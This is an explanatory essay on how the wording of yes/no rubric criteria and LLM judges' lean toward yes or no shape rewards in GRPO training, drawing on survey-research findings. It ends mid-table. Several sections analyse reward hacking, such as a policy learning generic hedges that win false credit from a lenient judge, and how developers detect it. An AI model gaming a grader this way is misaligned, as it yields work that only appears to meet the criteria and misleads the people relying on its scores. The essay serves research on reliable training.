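# How question wording in rubric-based LLM graders shapes the rewards models learn

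## How yes/no criteria become a training reward, and what survey research found about question wording

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. A second language model, the judge, then answers a weighted list of yes/no questions about each response. The list is called a rubric, each question is a criterion, and each answer is a verdict. Software adds up the weighted verdicts into a number, the reward, and training makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of responses that received higher rewards. Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers to yes/no questions depend on the wording. If a judge's verdicts also depend on the wording, the reward would too.

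### From one verdict to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a medical rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks. The rubric has seven criteria, and one of the two most heavily weighted requires "a clear recommendation" of about 150 mEq over those four hours.

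Suppose a response works out the 780, then advises starting with 150 mEq over four hours, without explaining why the first dose is so much smaller. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the dosing criterion, and returns a yes. That is an easy call. A response advising "somewhere between 100 and 200" would be a harder one, and the words "clear" and "about" would then decide the matter. For the six criteria with positive weights, the verdicts might come out like this:

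| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | 4 | no | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and his blood values | 3 | no | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | no | 0 |

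The response earns 13 of 22 points, a reward of 0.59. With a no on the dosing criterion it would have earned 8 of 22, or 0.36. Gunjal and colleagues write the general rule as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where x is the prompt, ŷ the response, k the number of criteria and w_j the weight of criterion j. The term c_j is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

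The seventh criterion is a "pitfall" with a weight of −1. It applies when a response gives only the full calculated dose, and it reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A yes therefore indicates a fault, so this is a penalty criterion. In a footnote, Gunjal and colleagues describe the opposite convention, in which pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a yes earns credit. Their printed example from the science dataset follows that convention (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds) but also carries −1, which taken literally would penalize a response for getting the point right. For the training runs, they replaced the listed numbers with a fixed weight for each label, using 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. With those weights, the medical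 pitfall would reward the fault if the judge saw it as printed. These may be errors of presentation, but they show how easily a criterion's wording can conflict with the sign of its weight. The rubrics were written by language models, GPT-4o for the 20,166 medical prompts and o3-mini for the science ones.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, then uses the reward to train the policy, in this case the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the judge, gpt-4o-mini, scores them. GRPO compares each response's score with the group average, then raises the probability of responses above it and lowers the probability of those below. A reward of 0.59 therefore makes a response more likely in a group that averages 0.45 but less likely in one that averages 0.70. The medical rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average,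 so scoring one group takes about 120 verdicts. A single pass through the medical data takes around 2.4 million, of which people read at most a small fraction.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10 instead of separate verdicts. That variant did best. Compared with training on a judge's rating without any rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The weighted sum of verdicts also beat the untrained base model, though they call fixed weights potentially brittle. The HealthBench gain may be inflated, because gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, and a policy that had learned the judge's quirks would score higher. GPQA-Diamond has answer keys, so the smaller gain there is more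 reliable evidence. In another comparison, dropping all the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent. They suspect that model-written pitfalls are too vague to catch the mistakes a policy actually makes.

HealthBench comes from OpenAI, and physicians wrote its criteria. It contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, and involved 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the open-source testing tool Inspect. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. In the documentation's worked example, a patient with diabetes is afraid of starting insulin. A response earns 6 points for addressing her fear of needles and loses 8 for fabricating clinical information. The judge checks one criterion per call, and the score is the sum of points for all criteria met, divided by the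 total positive points available. A response that meets all four positive criteria scores 22 out of 22. If the judge also answered yes to "Fabricates additional clinical information", the score would drop to 14 out of 22. Scores can fall below zero when a response loses more points than it earns.

HealthBench also includes a way to check the judge, by comparing more than 60,000 of its verdicts with those of physicians. The Inspect Evals maintainers tested three judges this way, including the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no statistically significant difference, so they kept gpt-4o-mini although they consider it outdated. At least among small judges, then, a newer model does not necessarily agree more with physicians.

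### The probability of "yes" as a reward

The practice of rewarding a model according to yes/no answers is older than these rubrics. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described a system at OpenAI for teaching a chatbot when and how to refuse. They had noticed that language models classify text more accurately when asked a narrow question, such as whether it contains an apology, than when asked to rate it against a long policy document. So they broke the policy into short statements called propositions, for example that the response contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language about the user.

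Their judge could answer only "yes" or "no", but the system never rounded its answer to one or the other. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and Mu and colleagues used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely each proposition was to be true. That estimate became a feature, φ_i, in a linear formula:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \phi_i$$

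R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons to predict how helpful a response is. The sum after it is the safety part. Other features combined several propositions. To estimate how likely a response was to be an ideal refusal, for example, the system multiplied the probabilities of the relevant propositions and normalized the result. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right behavior was to comply, to refuse briefly or to refuse with sympathy. Mu and colleagues had a model write sets of good and bad responses, for instance one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that gave the user the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the responses in each set in the right order.

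When the judge's probability of answering yes is used as a feature, rewording a question can change the reward without changing the answer, for example by moving the probability from 0.70 to 0.85. With hard yes/no verdicts, rewording matters only if it flips the verdict.

Mu and colleagues checked their judges against 518 hand-labeled responses. The smallest of the four judge models averaged 43.8 percent accuracy, worse than random guessing, and accuracy rose with model size to 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 percent. The figure for the largest is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the judge's instructions on the same 518 responses. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the trained policy scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful.

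Verdicts can also reach a policy indirectly, through a separate reward model. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model rate pairs of responses on the five most relevant of 100 safety rules. They used the ratings to label one response in each pair as better, then trained a reward model on those labels. The ratings run from 0 to 1, so the method is only similar to a yes/no rubric. Any effect of a rule's wording would be built into the reward model, where it is harder to find.

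By 2026 rubrics had spread well beyond medicine and safety. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed their use in evaluation, in reinforcement learning and in agents that generate their own standards, across fields including law and finance. They call a rubric "atomic" when each criterion is a yes/no check rather than a measure of degree, and they put both HealthBench and Rule Based Rewards in that class. Because the survey covers published research, it is a poorer guide to how much of the training at the largest companies uses rubrics.

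### What happens when people answer such questions

The standard way to study question wording is the split-ballot experiment, in which a survey organization randomly divides its sample, gives each half a different version of a question, and compares the answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected many such experiments in a 1981 book, and Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reviewed the evidence on wording, form and placement for the Royal Statistical Society. Psychologists later modeled how respondents answer questions. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the available answers. Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski organized *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000) around much the same sequence. Errors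 can arise at each step, and four of the resulting effects have obvious counterparts in rubrics.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content. The cleanest test is a flipped pair, the same question in two opposite forms, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". A consistent person agrees with one and disagrees with the other. Across ten studies that Krosnick reviews, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with a statement, while only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22 percent agreed with both statements in a pair and 10 percent disagreed with both. Researchers have also compared agree/disagree items with questions that offer a choice between two views, and in eight studies the agree/disagree form drew 14 percent more support. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10 percent and reports comparable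 evidence for yes/no questions. The effect also persists over time. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes a split ballot on women in politics in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, where the wording effect found in 1974 generally appeared again in 1982.

Why people acquiesce is less settled. Psychologists have mostly attributed it to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference toward an interviewer of higher status, though Krosnick counts as many studies against the status explanation as for it. His own explanation is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an answer that is good enough. People tend to look first for reasons to accept a claim, and someone who is tired or not much interested stops before reaching the reasons to reject it. In the extreme case, the person agrees without thinking because it is polite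 to agree. Consistent with this, acquiescence is more common on difficult questions, among people with weaker cognitive skills, when respondents are tired, and on the telephone. But people who care little about a topic do not acquiesce more than people who care a lot, which is contrary to what satisficing predicts.

The second effect is error on negated items. In the best-known case, the Roper Organization asked Americans in November 1992 whether it seemed possible or impossible to them "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". To affirm that the Holocaust took place, a respondent had to say it was impossible that it never happened. The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* reports that 22 percent answered "possible" and another 12 percent did not know. Gallup put the original question to half of a new sample and a clearer version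 to the other half, and concluded that real doubters numbered a fifth or less of what the first poll had suggested. In March 1994 Roper repeated the survey with a new wording, which let respondents answer "possible" or say they felt certain that it happened. JTA's *New AJCommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust, Refutes Earlier Survey* reports that the 22 percent fell to 1.1, and that 8 percent were unsure. Gallup's comparison of random halves is the better experiment, because the two Roper polls were sixteen months apart and the second changed the answer options as well as the negation. Acquiescence can hardly explain the error, because the question offered both answers rather than a single claim to agree with.

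The simplest explanation is that people miss the negating word. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) lists this inattention among the causes of inconsistent answers. Even careful readers can answer inconsistently, because a negated statement is often not the exact opposite of the plain one. Someone who does not enjoy parties may not dislike them either. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (2025) makes this point and adds that negatively worded items are worse at separating people who truly differ. Despite these problems, questionnaire designers still use reversed items because mixing directions is a standard control for acquiescence. Testing a judge with flipped pairs has the same problems, since a judge that says yes to both forms may lean toward yes or may have misread the "not".

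A double-barreled question asks two things but allows one answer. The rubric equivalent is a compound criterion, such as the one in the sodium bicarbonate example, which requires the response to use the patient's weight and also his pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values. A response that uses only the weight meets part of the criterion. Survey textbooks treat double-barreled questions as a drafting fault, but there is no accepted effect size to compare with Krosnick's 10 percent. The problem arises at the last of the four steps, because a person who would say yes to one half and no to the other finds no option that fits. Krosnick reports that respondents generally choose from the options offered even when the best answer is missing, so the researcher gets a yes or no and cannot tell which half it refers to.

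One kind of order effect comes from the order of questions. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters from abroad. Just over a third said yes when this question came first, but 73 percent said yes when they had first been asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The wording was the same both times, but the earlier question had supplied a standard for answering the later one. The usual explanation is that people who had just claimed a right for their own side felt bound, in fairness, to grant it to the other. Krosnick's review reports another finding that may matter as much for a judge that sees many criteria in one prompt. People show more similar levels of acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, on items that are closer together, which suggests that the tendency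 may be partly temporary.

The other form concerns the order of the answers. In Krosnick's review, any order effects favored the early choices when people read them from a page, and nearly always favored the late ones when an interviewer read them aloud. He attributes the first pattern to people stopping at the first acceptable answer, and the second to the last option being freshest in memory. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* covers questions with only two answers, the kind most similar to a yes/no criterion. It reports that people favored the last option more strongly when the question encouraged them to hear all the choices before forming a view.

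### Why a judge is an odd sort of respondent

Some parts of this apply to language models more readily than others. Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a hard task, low ability and low motivation. A small judge model grading a long medical response plausibly meets the first two, and the accuracy figures from Mu and colleagues do fall steeply as the judge gets smaller. But we would expect weaker models to make more mistakes under any theory, so this is little evidence that they satisfice. A finding that the extra mistakes lean toward yes would be stronger evidence.

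Much of the explanation for how people respond to question wording has no evident counterpart in LLM judges. With one criterion per call, a judge starts afresh each time, so it cannot tire, and it has no interviewer to defer to or reason to rush. It may still lean toward yes, perhaps because developers train chat models to be agreeable, or because "yes" is more likely than "no" to follow a question in the training text. A judge could also misread "not" because of how it processes a sentence, rather than through a lapse of attention. These explanations are guesses, and the survey literature offers no way to decide between them.

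The task also differs, because an attitude question has no correct answer apart from what the person thinks, whereas most criteria are either true or false of a text the judge can read. The closest human evidence therefore comes from factual questions, which Krosnick reports people answer correctly more often when the correct answer is yes. Surveys also put their questions to a thousand people, some of whom acquiesce much more than others. A training run usually relies on a single judge, so no other respondents dilute its biases.

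The remedy for excessive agreement depends on its cause. A shorter questionnaire will help if people agree too much because they are tired. But if an LLM judge agrees too much because "yes" is the more likely word, cutting the rubric from twenty criteria to seven won't help. It would make more sense to check which criteria add reward for a "yes" and which subtract it.

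## How an error on one criterion changes what the policy is pushed toward

A judge that answers yes too often changes what the policy learns only when its errors affect some criteria or some responses more than others. GRPO compares each response's reward with the other rewards in its group, so an error that raises every reward equally has no effect.

### A model of judge error

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes on a criterion. Let a be the probability of false credit, a yes when the response does not meet the criterion, and b the probability of false refusal, a no when it does. Let s be 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. When s is 0, the judge says yes with probability a. When s is 1, it says yes with probability 1 − b. The expected verdict v, meaning its average over many such cases, is therefore

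$$E[v \mid s] = a(1-s) + (1-b)s = a + (1-a-b)\,s$$

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for tasks with a single right-or-wrong reward, such as math problems. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) labels the factor (1 − a − b) as J, after Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that outputs yes equally often whether or not the response meets the criterion.

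Neither paper covers a weighted list of criteria. The extension to rubrics that follows is an original derivation, and its worked numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the weights w_k add up to 1, and each criterion k has its own error rates. Response i then has the expected reward

$$E[R_i] = \sum_k w_k a_k + \sum_k w_k (1-a_k-b_k)\, s_{ik}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a_k and b_k are the same for every response to the prompt, the first sum is the same for all of them and disappears:

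$$E[R_i - \bar{R}] = \sum_k w_k (1-a_k-b_k)(s_{ik} - \bar{s}_k)$$

Here s̄_k is the share of the group that meets criterion k. The difference on the left is the response's advantage, before GRPO rescales it.

### Constant leans cancel, but weights shrink

A rubric might have two equally weighted criteria, so a response that meets only one of them should get a reward of 0.50. Criterion A is clearly worded, and the judge wrongly credits 5 percent of the responses that don't meet it and wrongly denies credit to 5 percent of those that do. Criterion B is loosely worded, and the same two error rates are 50 percent and 10 percent. A response that meets only A has expected verdicts of 0.95 on A and 0.50 on B, so its expected reward is 0.725. A response that meets only B has expected verdicts of 0.05 on A and 0.90 on B, so its expected reward is 0.475.

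The last column of the table swaps B's error rates, making the judge harsh on B (10 percent false credit, 50 percent false refusal) instead of lenient.

| The response meets | Deserved reward | Expected, lenient on B | Expected, harsh on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.925 | 0.725 |
| only A | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.525 |
| only B | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| neither | 0.00 | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| Group average | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

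Every reward in the harsh column is 0.20 lower than in the lenient column, and so is the average. Subtracting the average therefore gives the same four advantages (+0.325, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.325) regardless of whether the judge is harsh or lenient.

The lean cancels fully only if it raises the chance of a yes equally for responses that meet the criterion and responses that do not. That could easily happen with the probability-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, if a rewording raised the judge's probability of yes equally for the whole group. With hard verdicts, extra false credit usually also narrows the gap between the two kinds of response, and this narrowing does not cancel. Cancellation also requires the judge to apply the same criteria to the whole group. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that randomly leaves criteria out of the reward at each training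 step. The method leaves out the same criteria for every response to a prompt, because rewards based on different criteria would not be comparable. Similarly, if each response in a group were graded with a different paraphrase, differences between the paraphrases would show up as differences between the responses.

With a perfect judge, the response that meets only A and the response that meets only B would both have an advantage of zero. With the example's judge, GRPO reinforces the first and discourages the second because, after shrinkage, meeting A raises the expected reward by 0.45 and meeting B raises it by only 0.20. The rubric gives the criteria equal weights, but A counts more than twice as much in training, and neither the rubric nor the average reward shows this. Even doubling B's weight would leave it slightly behind A, since 2 × 0.40 is less than 0.90.

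*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports results that fit this. It compares equal weights and a benchmark's official weights with weights that a small network learned from the judge's scores and the types of criteria. The learned weights improved the ordering of responses in nine of ten settings, but the network could have picked up things other than judge error. A criterion's influence also depends on how much the responses differ on it, the last factor in the formula. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that assigned points encode how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates the current responses.

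Rad and colleagues argue that, for a single right-or-wrong reward, the policy can make up for the shrinkage by training longer. In their model, errors slow learning but do not change its outcome as long as J is above zero. El Mansouri and colleagues find a strictly worse end point because they include the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and a penalty of fixed strength has more influence when the reward signal is weaker. With several criteria, uneven errors can also change what the policy learns, even if equal errors on all criteria would only delay it. Suppose a word limit leaves room to satisfy A or B but not both. A perfect judge would not push the policy toward either one, while the judge in the example would push it toward A for as long as training lasted.

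If J falls below zero, the criterion pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Rad and colleagues saw accuracy decline in that case when they trained models on programming tasks with artificial grading errors. In a rubric, one criterion could have a negative J, perhaps because the judge misreads a reversed wording, while the other criteria keep the total reward rising.

These figures are all averages, but each actual verdict is a yes or a no. If the judge's errors are independent, the response that meets only A outscores the response that meets only B in about 50 percent of single comparisons, ties in 45 percent and loses in just under 5 percent. Subtracting the group average removes little of this randomness. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates that if each response's reward has an independent random error, the subtraction removes only a sixteenth of the error's variance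 in a group of 16. Yazdani and colleagues flipped rubric verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with the originals, using a similarity score where 100 percent means the same direction and zero means no relation. At a corruption level of 10 percent, with the flips confined to a fixed 30 percent of the criteria, similarity fell to between 52 and 69 percent, depending on the dataset.

This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the figures compare advantages group by group, and independent errors average out over thousands of groups. The judge in that study, GPT-5.5, was also far more consistent than assumed in the test. When it gave three verdicts on the same question, only 1.27 percent of them differed from the majority. But repeating a question reveals only random error, so it would not expose a judge that always credits a certain phrase.

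### Errors that follow a feature of the response

So far a and b have been the same for every response. Now suppose two responses do equally well on A and both fail B. One hedges with general cautions that touch on B's subject, and the judge wrongly credits it with meeting B 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the other, which doesn't hedge. B carries half the weight, so the hedged response has an expected reward 0.15 higher. GRPO subtracts the average reward, but this doesn't remove the gap, so training makes hedging more likely.

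With false refusal at 10 percent, B would contribute 0.45 to the reward of a response that really met it, compared with 0.30 for the hedged response and 0.15 for the plain one. Hedging therefore gives the policy half the gain it would get from meeting B, and is probably easier to learn. Once every response hedges, meeting B adds only 0.15 instead of 0.30, so the bias rewards hedging and also weakens the incentive to meet the criterion.

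Whether hedging raises the total reward depends on its effect on the other criteria. Meeting A is worth 0.45, so hedging raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of meeting A by more than a third. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an arithmetic checker. Two factors largely explained the damage: how often the wrongly rewarded feature initially appeared, and whether answers with it were otherwise better or worse than average. Random errors mostly delayed learning in their runs. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and likewise conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate. Most of that evidence comes from math and code, so applying it to rubrics is partly an inference.

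*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a real case much like the hedged response. A patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit. To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content a criterion required while keeping the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. As a control, the researchers deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, and the two judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 percent of cases, respectively.

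Those rates are too high to use as a general value for a, because every response in the test had already earned credit once. The test shows that responses often keep credit without the required content. It cannot show how much the generic statements contribute (the difference between 0.60 and 0.30 in the example), because it has no version with both kinds of content deleted.

Changing the weights cannot fix this kind of error. Yazdani and colleagues developed a method to estimate each response's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts, accounting for how well each criterion separates good responses from poor ones. At a corruption level of 20 percent, it recovered the original advantages better than a plain score in all 19 combinations of dataset, model and group size when the flips fell on a subset of criteria. When the extra credit went to longer responses, the method did worse than the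 plain score in all 19. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which uses the same (1 − a − b) algebra for another purpose, also warns that the simplification fails when errors depend on the response.

### Ties and the standard deviation

After subtracting the average, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it cannot change their signs or order. Yang and colleagues prove that it also cancels any other scale factor the whole group shares. Dividing a rubric's score by its total weight, as Gunjal and colleagues do, therefore does not change the standardized advantages.

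The division does change how strongly each prompt affects the policy, and it can greatly magnify a small error. Suppose 15 of 16 responses earn the same reward and one earns more because the judge wrongly credited it on one criterion. Its standardized advantage is about 3.9 whether that criterion is worth 0.01 or 0.50, so a low weight doesn't reduce the error's effect when the rewards are otherwise equal. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem with rewards that combine accuracy and length. If all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO may reinforce one simply for being shorter. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so small differences in reward produce small advantages.

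The division also restores some of the effect of a judge's leniency or harshness that subtraction removed. Suppose B is the only criterion and one response in five meets it. The lenient judge marks B as met in 58 percent of responses and the harsh judge in 18 percent. The expected reward gap between responses that meet B and those that don't is 0.40 under both judges, but rewards vary more under the lenient one, so division turns the gap into 0.81 for the lenient judge and 1.04 for the harsh one. If four in five responses met B, these two figures would be swapped. False credit should therefore do more harm than false refusal on hard prompts, and less on easy ones. In the programming runs of Rad and colleagues, false credit did slightly more harm than false refusal at the same J. This explanation is plausible there because even the model trained without errors solved only about a fifth of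 the problems.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. Such ties are common when the judge passes nearly every response. Suppose a rubric has one criterion, half of a group of 16 responses meet it, and the judge passes all the good responses and 98 percent of the bad ones. All 16 will pass about 85 percent of the time, and the policy will then learn nothing about the criterion from the group. If the judge instead failed 2 percent of all responses at random, 72 percent of groups would tie, and the reward differences in the rest would be only noise, which dividing by the standard deviation would magnify. In a longer rubric, the other criteria could still separate the responses, and a criterion that every response passes would not affect the advantages.

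*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that a group of responses with tied scores contributes no policy gradient, however high the scores are, and finds that ties almost always come from criteria that every response satisfies. The policy may have mastered these criteria, or the judge may approve anything, and the training reward looks the same in both cases. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) says a rubric reward should vary whenever responses differ in quality, and should keep partial credit because a single pass-or-fail score would produce more ties.

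Errors that responses share also make ties more likely. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored groups of eight math answers with rule-based checkers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group, though some of this may reflect how hard each problem was. Xin also notes that a tied group can still change the model through the penalty for drifting from the original model.

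Ties also complicate the cancellation result. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, among groups that do not tie, the group average tends to overstate the expected reward when fewer than half of responses pass and understate it when more than half do. A good answer to a hard prompt then gets too little credit. In the example with one good response in five, the harsh judge passed 18 percent of responses and the lenient judge 58 percent, so the judge's lean would determine whether the average tends to be too high or too low.

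### Where a constant lean does matter

A judge's lean cancels in GRPO only because GRPO compares each response with others in its group. Any method that uses the score itself keeps the lean. For example, developers might build a training set from only the responses that get a yes on both A and B. If the four kinds of response in the table are equally common and errors are independent, the lenient judge passes 35 percent of responses, and 61 percent of those meet both criteria. The harsh judge passes 15 percent, and 79 percent of those meet both, even though the two judges gave identical advantages before rescaling. Gupta and Joshi report a related result from math, where a checker with 25 to 39 percent precision improved training when its verdicts were used as soft weights but harmed it when they were used as a hard filter.

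A rule that ended training at an average reward of 0.60 would likewise stop with the lenient judge and continue with the harsh one, even if the responses were identical. If developers choose training prompts by average reward, a loosely worded criterion will also make a prompt look easier than it is, and they may drop the prompt although the policy still has much to learn from it.

Comparisons between judges need the most care because researchers use them to detect reward hacking. Yang and colleagues score the same responses with the training judge and a stronger reference judge. They ignore the size of the gap between the scores, reasoning that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant and so cannot make the reference score fall while the training score rises. That is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but fixed error rates can move the two scores in opposite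 directions. Suppose the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet A and 15 points less likely to meet B. The deserved reward falls by 0.025, but the lenient judge's score rises by 0.015 because errors on B have reduced that criterion's influence. Quality declines, although the policy has learned no trick for fooling the judge. Finding the cause requires comparing the two judges' verdicts on each criterion, as Yang and colleagues also did for the responses at step 600.

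## Judges that lean toward yes or toward no

Acquiescence in people is a bias toward agreement, but language models don't all lean the same way. Some answer yes too often, others answer no too often, and a single model can switch when the question or the answer format changes. Researchers took a while to notice this, and pairing the counts from one prominent study differently reverses its conclusion for four of the five models it tested.

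### Early tests on survey questions and legal texts

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 176 questions from an American opinion panel against versions rewritten to invite agreement. One original question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered yes or no. Nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times. They showed no consistent human-like pattern. They also changed their answers when the researchers added typos, which don't affect people's answers, so a changed answer was weak evidence of acquiescence. These models are long out of date, and "wouldn't you agree" is a poor test phrase because it's unclear what a "no" means.

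Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected to that ambiguity and ran a much larger test with plainer wording. Five models classified legal texts in nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun phrased each item in five ways. In the neutral version, the model might be asked what kind of clause a passage was and told to answer "Valid" or "Void". The other four versions were yes-or-no questions: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", the same question with "Don't you agree", and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

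The first option (here "valid") lost support in the yes/no form, whereas it should have gained support if the models acquiesced as people do. In English, the number of answers equivalent to the second option rose by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. These percentages are high partly because some models seldom chose that option in the neutral form, but the rise was still large as a share of all 3,394 English items, at 15 to 41 percentage points. Braun concluded that models lean toward the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

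| Model | Rise in second-option answers, neutral to yes/no form (points) | Share of yes answers across "agree" and "disagree" forms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 41 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 17 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 49% |

The neutral baseline is doubtful, however, because it always named the same option first. If a model favors whichever option comes first, the neutral form exaggerates support for that option, and any other format will seem to move answers toward the second. Braun's counts fit this explanation, since second-option answers rose for all five models in the plain, "agree" and "disagree" forms, even though that option meant "no" in the first two and "yes" in the third. A lean toward the word "no" would have made second-option answers rarer in the "disagree" form. Order is probably not the whole explanation. The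 yes/no prompts also named "Yes" first, so the pull toward the first option would have to be weaker for those words than for labels like "Valid". Braun never reversed the order, so it is unclear how much it mattered.

The "disagree" form also needs a different comparison, because a "no" there supports the first option, but Braun measured the change in "no" answers against the number of second-option answers in the neutral form. It makes more sense to treat "agree" and "disagree" as a flipped pair, to which a consistent model would answer yes half the time. The last column of the table adds up Braun's English counts this way. Four of the five models lean toward yes, and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with 38 percent of the claims but also disagreed with 92 percent of them when asked the other way.

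Even this does not show that all four acquiesce. Llama-3.1-8B answered yes to 67 percent of the "agree" questions and 59 percent of the "disagree" questions, roughly what we would expect if it overlooked the "dis-". Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, similarly objects that Braun's design runs in one direction and so cannot separate a preference for a word from agreement with a claim.

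### Flipped pairs put to judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 LLM judges on flipped pairs of questions. The judges decided whether answers to questions were truthful, whether responses gave usable help toward a prohibited goal, whether texts were toxic, and whether sentences were grammatical. The prohibited-goal task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each. Each item came with two opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The judge wrote a one-sentence rationale and then answered yes or no. A pair was inconsistent if the judge gave the same answer both times.

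| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, average of four tasks | Lean (points; plus is toward yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7% | +0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7% | −2.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2% | +1.29 |
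| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.19 |
| o4-mini | 7.6% | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.38 |

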